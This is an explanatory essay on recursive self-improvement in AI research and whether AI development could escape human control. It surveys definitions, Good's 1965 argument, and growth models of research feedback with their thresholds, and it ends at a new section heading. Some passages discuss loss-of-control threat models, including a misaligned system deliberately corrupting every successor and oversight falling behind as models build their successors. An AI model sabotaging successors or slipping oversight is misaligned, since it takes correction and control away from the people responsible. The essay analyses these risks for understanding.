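# Self-improving and interacting AI systems in infrastructure: could their development escape human control?

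## What the claim says and what it would take to show it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute even more to developing their successors. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next model. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up progress until people can no longer correct, halt or redirect it. They think the danger grows as AI systems work with one another and take on tasks in the networks, markets and services that societies depend on. In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned that losing control of AI could in the extreme case lead to human extinction, as Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. Others consider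 the loop unremarkable because people have always used tools to make better ones.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. These models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer runs data through the network, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The algorithms are the network's design and the procedure for adjusting its numbers. Better algorithms need less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability. Researchers track this as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model,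 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute produces the final model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, in which researchers test an idea before using it in a full training run. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the companies' own research.

After the first round of training, developers make the raw model useful through further training, called post-training. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes one influential method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and is then trained to be more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio credits the method with much of the recent gain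 in those two fields, but doubts that progress on checkable tasks carries over to everything else self-improvement would need. Developers also wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They can change the scaffold without retraining the model. A model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps is called an agent.

AI systems can now do some of the work at most of these points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training runs) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). According to Favaro and Clark, Anthropic's engineers can give the company's model, Claude, a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method. Claude also reviews code before it enters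 Anthropic's codebase, and it carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled researchers. People are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Knowing which results to trust may be the hardest of these to hand over. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just written a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang argues that a system may stop improving after one round if it can't tell whether what it just produced is good.

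### Good's argument and its missing premise

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition. Good was more hopeful than alarmed. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early,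 and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. Turing had been gloomier. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes him as saying in 1951 that he expected machines, at some stage, "to take control".

Good's forecast failed, so his argument has to be judged on its own. Its weak step is from "could design better machines" to "explosion". Suppose the first machine improves on its designers' work by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this way from one generation to the next. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records a premise of that kind from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed in 2010 that increases in intelligence bring proportionate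 increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether that holds for AI research is an empirical question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues respond directly to Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input slows the loop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in writings from 2001 and 2007 about a "seed AI" designed to modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what he meant as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance at a task. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are very hard to construct, and nobody builds frontier models that way.

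Recursive improvement today involves a whole research operation, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes as AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure working together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the entire research and development system as the thing that improves. This makes the loop harder to identify, because a growing AI share of the work doesn't prove that the gains feed into further improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) offers a useful way to check. An agent that fixes its answer after a failed test has improved only that answer. If it adds a tool to its own scaffold, later tasks benefit too. The process becomes recursive when the system changes the procedures that generate, judge or admit its future updates. Much of the literature blurs these cases. *Recursive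 Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together very different ambitions.

### One phrase, several meanings

Much of the public argument over whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun is about what the term means. Two researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have compared the definitions people use. Everyone agrees, according to their note, that RSI involves feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk count any such feedback as RSI. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.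 The METR researchers and their co-authors stopped using the term in a technical sense.

The term's meaning varies even in discussions of a single company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's report that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research, a month before Anthropic published its far stricter definition. Clark then distinguished autonomous, "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" kind in which AI companies' productivity gains compound. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, draws a similar line in *Iron Makes Iron* between weak recursion and strong recursion, which he thinks has never happened. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron.

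Whether RSI is under way depends on how it is defined. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and human researchers remained in charge. RSI is therefore under way by the loosest definition but not by Favaro and Clark's. Nobody knows whether it is under way by Lambert's definition, though a rough calibration that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made two months earlier put the feedback below the strength at which acceleration would sustain itself.

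The loose definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is better for testing the larger claim because it leaves the strength of the feedback and the share of the work humans still do to be measured. Toby Ord uses this definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where RSI covers everything from AI doing a very small part of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes gains that quickly taper off.

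"Intelligence explosion" is also defined in different ways. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The 22 researchers of September 2026 meant years of progress compressed into months. That is closer to ordinary usage, in which the term means very rapid growth in capability driven by RSI.

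### Four claims in one

The fear that AI development will escape human control through self-improvement and interaction bundles together four claims:

1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. AI systems, and the firms that build them, speed up one another.
3. Integration into infrastructure makes the process spread fast and makes it costly to stop.
4. People therefore lose control of where AI development goes.

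Showing that AI speeds up AI research requires measuring an increase in pace and having a reason to attribute it to AI. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a test, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation of the research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the results already pass that threshold. Ball is less impressed, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but AI research assistants run on inference compute, which every leading company has expanded enormously. If the acceleration depends on buying more machines to run the assistants, it is real but still limited by capital. Self-sustaining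 acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, is a much more demanding standard.

Showing mutual acceleration requires evidence of channels through which progress in one system or firm speeds up progress in another. Economists describe two such channels. Discoveries in one field can raise the rate of discovery in another, and rising output can pay for more research and more chips. Anthropic evidently believes that know-how spreads too, because it blacked out much of METR's report, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

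Claims about infrastructure depend on tight coupling, which means that parts of a system are so closely linked that a fault in one reaches others before anyone can step in. Faster AI research doesn't by itself make a power grid or a payment network fragile. One would have to show that AI systems carry faults or changes across such links and, separately, that switching them off has become expensive. Shared services show small signs of strain. Favaro and Clark report that GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion code submissions in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That growth is far from evidence that the platform can't be stopped.

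Even if the first three claims are all true, it does not follow that people would lose control. They could stay in control provided that oversight kept pace, and Ball points out that companies also use AI to monitor agents and do safety research. A society could also hand over its decisions to AI systems that had stopped improving years before, so evidence against an intelligence explosion is only partly reassuring.

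### Sudden and gradual loss of control

A trajectory here is the course of AI development across successive generations of systems: how fast capabilities rise, what purposes they serve, and who or what decides. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, halt or redirect AI systems or the trajectory. Controlling each system is not enough to control the trajectory, because every company might be able to shut down its own model at any moment while none could stop the overall advance of AI. Anthropic says that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads.

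Sudden loss of control happens within one or a few generations of models. Ord gives two reasons why recursive self-improvement (RSI) might cause it. Larger jumps in capability with each release would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also deliberately corrupt every system built after it.

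Gradual loss has no such moment. People delegate one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, while their ability to check the results shrinks. Favaro and Clark describe a version in which misalignment, rare in today's models, becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. People at Anthropic already struggle to keep up with the volume of code they have to review. Such a process could begin this way, but the backlog doesn't show that it has. Dawn Song of Meta, one of the 22 researchers, said in September 2026 that monitoring AI agents now requires AI.

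How fast AI capabilities grow is a separate question from whether humans lose control, which could happen in a slow takeoff and need not happen in a fast one. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Pace still affects how much warning people get. Gradual loss of control should leave traces, such as a falling share of decisions that anyone reviews or growing difficulty in turning systems off. Sudden loss might leave few, so the absence of such signs is weaker evidence against it.

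### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions and which quantities decide the outcome. It can show how strong feedback between systems or firms would have to be, but someone must still measure how strong it is. Controlled experiments can establish that a mechanism works, for instance that an agent can speed up a training program, though often on small systems and with a scoring rule that people fixed in advance. Developers' records offer the most direct view of how much research AI does, but the developers control them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR (2026) had earlier judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Case reports of failures in markets, grids or computer networks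 are the best evidence on infrastructure because they prove that something has happened at full scale and trace how it spread, but they don't show how often to expect it. Surveys measure beliefs, and people tend to overestimate their own productivity. Anthropic's research staff put their output at a median of four times what it would have been without AI, but the company assumed that the true figure was somewhat lower. Nobody can directly observe loss of control over the whole trajectory of AI development before it happens, so researchers can only gather evidence about its conditions and argue from those to the outcome.

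## When AI research speeds up AI research: the models and their thresholds

Nobody has to build a factory to use a better training method, so the loop could run faster through software than through hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore concentrates on a software-driven explosion, in which automated research speeds up progress through better algorithms, data and code alone. It concludes from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible. Whether one would happen depends on whether the extra research done by more capable AI speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, since researchers have already found the easier ones. Economists wrote equations for opposing effects like these long before anyone applied the equations to AI.

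### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A stand for the level of AI technology. The simplest model makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level feeds back into further progress. As Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r decides the shape of the curve:

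- At r = 0, A rises by the same amount every year, which gives a straight line.
- Between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate falls. At r = 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of time.
- At r = 1, A grows by a constant percentage, like savings at compound interest. This is exponential growth.
- Above 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The curve bends towards a vertical line and passes every finite level before a definite date.

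The infinity in the last case marks a date by which something outside the equation must have taken over, such as a physical limit.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires r to be above 1, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With r = 0.5, the second takes 17 months and the third takes two years. With r = 1, every doubling takes a year. With r = 1.5, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six, and infinitely many doublings would take about three years and five months in total.

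### From human researchers to AI researchers

This equation leaves out the researchers. The economist Charles Jones included them in a 1995 model of how ideas drive economic growth, which much of the recent work on AI adapts:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Teams work on the same ideas and spend time coordinating, so twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. With λ = 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The larger β is, the more each advance increases the research needed for the next.

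If the number of researchers stays fixed, progress slows in percentage terms because the exponent on A, 1−β, is below 1. The percentage growth rate of A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so steady exponential progress requires a growing workforce. When growth is steady, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort equals λ/β, so the balance between the two exponents can be measured. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

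Now suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. A company with a fixed stock of computers can run as many artificial researchers as its software efficiency allows. If A measures that efficiency, then

L = compute × A

Doubling the efficiency means twice as many copies on the same machines. In Jones's equation, A^λ now multiplies A^(1−β), which gives

dA/dt = δ·compute^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

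This is the simple growth equation again, with r = 1+λ−β. Here r exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β, meaning the extra researchers gained from each improvement outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then with a fixed human workforce r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. With an AI workforce, which grows with its own results, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, even though the research is just as difficult.

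Ord observes that this strictly models an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the company gets more researchers but none cleverer than the first. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent. That reading depends on the starting assumption that the copies can do all of the research. They would also need computers for their experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate over whether a shortage of compute would hold them back.

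### What past software progress implies

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use an imaginary company to show when AI research speeds up and when it slows. The company's computers can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. In the model, efficiency would then reach infinity eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling of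 efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before and slows if it takes more.

To measure this in real research, Eth and Davidson use the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They call this number r, but r is already the exponent in the growth equation, so we call theirs s here. In Jones's model, s is λ/β. Both r and s have their threshold at 1, but away from it their values differ, with r = 1 + λ·(1 − 1/s). For their illustrations, Eth and Davidson assume that no effort is duplicated, so λ is 1 and r = 2 − 1/s.

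Researchers can estimate s while people still do the research. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Converting with λ = 1 gives an r of about 1.3, with a range of 0.75 to 1.6. Epoch's central estimates of s for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson also make a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. They compare a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an s of about 4. After allowing for post-training methods and new capabilities, which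 the efficiency figures largely miss, their best guess is 1 to 4.

They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Past researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the extra experiments it allowed. Each new scale of computing may also have offered easy ideas to find, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing. With λ = 1, the lower range corresponds to r between 0 and 1.5. That covers everything from straight-line growth to a curve heading for a vertical line, so the estimate can't settle whether an explosion would follow. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that the image-recognition data concern the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the efficiency of running them. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion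 Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) argues that claims in this debate rest on weak data and misspecified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which software doubles in one month when AI takes over all the research. With s = 0.7, below the threshold, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That may be comparable to the current yearly rate of progress from software, hardware and spending combined, and the systems would already be able to do AI research by themselves. With s = 3, above the threshold, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In either case, keeping oversight in step with capability could be a serious problem during the first few doublings.

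### When people and AI share the research

Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies before then. It uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Their condition follows an improvement around the loop:

return to research × effort response × capability response > 1

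The return to research, λ/β in Jones's terms, is how much growth in algorithmic efficiency a given growth in research effort sustains. Research effort combines the work of human staff, the work of AI assistants and the compute used for experiments. The effort response is how much this effort rises when models become more capable. The capability response is how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of these three quantities is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to support a further gain of more than 1%, and the acceleration sustains itself. The model of full automation is a special case in which doubling efficiency doubles research labour, so the effort and capability responses multiply to 1 and only λ/β matters.

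To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. They base the figure for effort on estimates that the number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They set the capability response at 6.5, based on the relation between models' training compute and their ECI scores, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

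The effort response must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic's research effort would have had to rise by 15% when it switched models. The choice of scale doesn't affect the product of the two responses, because if every gain counted for twice as many points, the capability response would double and the effort response per point would halve.

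No direct measurement of the effort response exists. Cunningham and colleagues make do with uplift, the factor by which using AI raises a person's output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. That is well below 15%. The whole product comes to a little under 0.6. (The staff were describing their work with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the match between the uplift and the 16 points is loose.)

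### How easily the answer changes

The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process, including post-training. The table applies their condition to each estimate while keeping growth in research effort at threefold. Only the 15% threshold in the first row is their result. The other thresholds and the last column are additional calculations using their formula.

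| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | The same rise over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | about 15% | about 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | about 13% | about 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | about 7% | about 3-fold |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Changing this one input, for which published estimates differ by a factor of three, therefore reverses the conclusion. But if research effort has been growing about 3.7-fold a year rather than threefold, the threshold returns to 9%. Effort may well have grown that fast recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The method would also stop working during an acceleration, because dividing one growth rate by the other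 gives the return to research only while progress is steady.

The self-reported fourfold uplift is also doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers produced figures of only 1.4 to 2. Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would describe only staff output, which is one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. One 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a frontier model. Economic theory predicts that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its proportional effect on output. On that assumption, a fourfold rise in staff output would raise research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point. This rough calculation, which again is not in the paper, puts the effort response far below even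 the 7% threshold.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effort response is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, above the original threshold.

The effort response can also be checked using spending, which doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Data that Epoch AI published in 2023 imply that improving a model by one ECI point adds about as much research as running 15 to 30% more copies of it. The effort response is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. By this measure, it would reach the 7% threshold if the share were between a quarter and a half, and the 15% threshold if the share were between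 a half and the whole. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, the loop is below the threshold for now. It would move closer as companies shifted money from staff and experiments to running AI systems for research, and this shift would appear in their accounts.

The corrections to the uplift figure are larger than the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, so feedback through software alone is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, though confidence in this conclusion is low. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" in a piece for METR and intend it as a first draft. They consider the link from model capability to the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The software loop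 also leaves out feedback through chip design and through the revenue that pays for more compute, both of which would strengthen the overall feedback.

The capability response of 6.5 assumes that a better algorithm is worth as much as a proportionate increase in training compute. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on this. They estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so part of the benefit appears only in large training runs. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how much this could matter with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality (A) or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 units and A is 50, capability is 5,000, and doubling A doubles it. Once A reaches 100, any better algorithms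 the company's AI researchers discover don't raise capability until the company gets more compute.

The appendix also argues in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If the supply of compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past progress, made while compute was growing, may therefore understate what AI researchers could achieve without that growth.

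### Fast progress in only some skills or components

The models so far treat capability as one number, but the loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow capability from the broad capability that most economic work requires. In their model, better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. An AI system could thus improve rapidly at optimising training code while its usefulness in a hospital or a law firm rose slowly. Broad capability would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving it about as much as they do now. That might not happen if tasks outside research need data that the company doesn't have.

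Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than across the board. This would favour tasks whose results can be checked, such as software, mathematics and games. Ord argues that current methods might not succeed at other tasks even with unlimited computing power. But a narrow acceleration could become a broad one if an AI system that is good only at research discovered a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

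The loop can also stall because of limits within the research itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the gain to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement can bring it above twofold. Progress would look self-sustaining for a time and then stop, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some components also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least with designing new network architectures,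 where checking takes many.

A spurt of this kind makes measurements hard to interpret, because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration could hold this year and fail the next. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1, measured over a limited range, as only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, and one below 1 as equally limited evidence against it. He adds that the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is less of a problem for algorithmic efficiency, because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute, than for measures of intelligence, which have no such natural unit.

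A temporary spurt can still be large. In the example with two processes, the part that AI couldn't improve used half the compute, which capped the gain at twofold. If that part used only 1%, the gain could reach a hundredfold before progress stalled.

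## How fast the loop can run: delays, scarce inputs and ceilings

The growth equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up research. In practice, gains arrive in rounds. A better training method speeds up the next discovery only after a company has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Toby Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term that population biologists and epidemiologists also use. His August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the generation time determines whether growth can approach infinity by a definite date.

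### Why the rounds would have to get shorter

In the simple growth equation with r = 2, k = 1, time in years and A starting at 1, continuous growth takes A past every finite level before the end of the first year. If the same rule is applied in yearly rounds, so that A rises by A² at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date because a finite number of rounds have ended and each has added a finite amount. The same is true for rounds of any fixed length, however steeply the gains grow.

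If rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, computing speed can grow past every finite level in a finite time. Ord reworks an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research behind faster chips, and each round doubles computing speed. The AI researchers run on those chips, so they also work twice as fast and finish the next round in half the time. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. These lengths add up to four years, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years and computing speed passes every finite level.

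The rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If the nth round lasted 2/n years, the rounds would take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. Their length would still approach zero, but the hundredth round would end after about ten years and the thousandth after about fifteen, and the total would grow without limit. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to more than any finite amount. Adding a single point in each round is therefore sufficient if the rounds shrink fast enough, but no gain is large enough if their total time is infinite.

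If none of Solomonoff's rounds could take less than a month, the first five would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, raising computing speed 32-fold in just under four years. The sixth would take a month instead of about three weeks, and every later round would also take a month. Speed would then double monthly, which is ordinary exponential growth but still multiplies speed by 4,096 in a year.

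Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how long each round of self-improvement takes. An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but the model inside stays the same and the improvements soon run out. Finding a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that training runs alone can last three months or more. It suggests that developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by training more efficiently so that a given capability takes less time to reach, but it considers it unclear how far either could go.

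If each round improves AI by the same proportion, Ord expects four phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth, as it does now. AI then takes over more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but faster than under human research. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches a ceiling, which could lie well below the limits of intelligence itself because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might reach their limits first.

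Ord worries about even the mildest version, in which AI makes all AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Companies would then get through a decade of progress every year.

### A reproduction number for research

Shorter rounds speed up whatever the loop does, but the gains might still fade from one round to the next. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences addresses this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* with a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

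reproduction number = (gain × share that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

The gain is how much an advance in AI would raise the productivity of later research if companies could use all of it. The share that survives is the fraction of that gain left after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Suppose an advance could make later research 4% more productive, but half of that is lost because results fail their tests or wait for human review. The advance also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes further progress 1.6% harder. The reproduction number is then 2/1.6, or 1.25, so an extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If further progress became 2.5% harder instead, the number would be 0.8 and the effect would die away. The threshold at 1 is closely related to the elasticity condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived.

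Hiring more staff or buying more chips doesn't change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. It makes both the gains and the harder problems arrive sooner. Extra compute helps the loop cross the threshold only if it also increases the gain or the share that survives. A company could therefore have fast progress without self-amplifying progress, or the reverse.

The delay before an improvement returns as better research also sets a speed limit. However much research a company does, an extra improvement can't grow faster than

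ln(R)/τ

per year, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay in years. This amounts to multiplying the improvement by R once per delay. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, it grows at most 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to about fivefold.

Burtsev then simulates several strengths of feedback. He uses two milestones: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a set of important tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks. The table gives his results, along with peak reproduction numbers additionally calculated from his formula.

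| Gain from feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. On a scale from today's AI (0) to the limit of current methods (1), Burtsev placed AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. He chose the 24 years to match expert surveys, and he picked values of the gain that would produce clearly different curves. No one has measured the gain, the surviving share or the rate at which research gets harder. The 72 years are just as arbitrary, since moving ASI to 0.7 would cut them to 32. The scenarios also assume that power supplies and data centres grow as fast as the software requires.

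The pattern across the rows is more informative. Feedback too weak to amplify itself still brings ASI forward by about 22 years, because it adds to progress at every step. At a gain of 3, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years early. Amplification ends in every scenario because research gets harder near the limit. A breakthrough that moved the limit could start it again. (Burtsev also applies the model to networks of companies, where improvements pass from one to another.)

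### Whether AI researchers need more experiments

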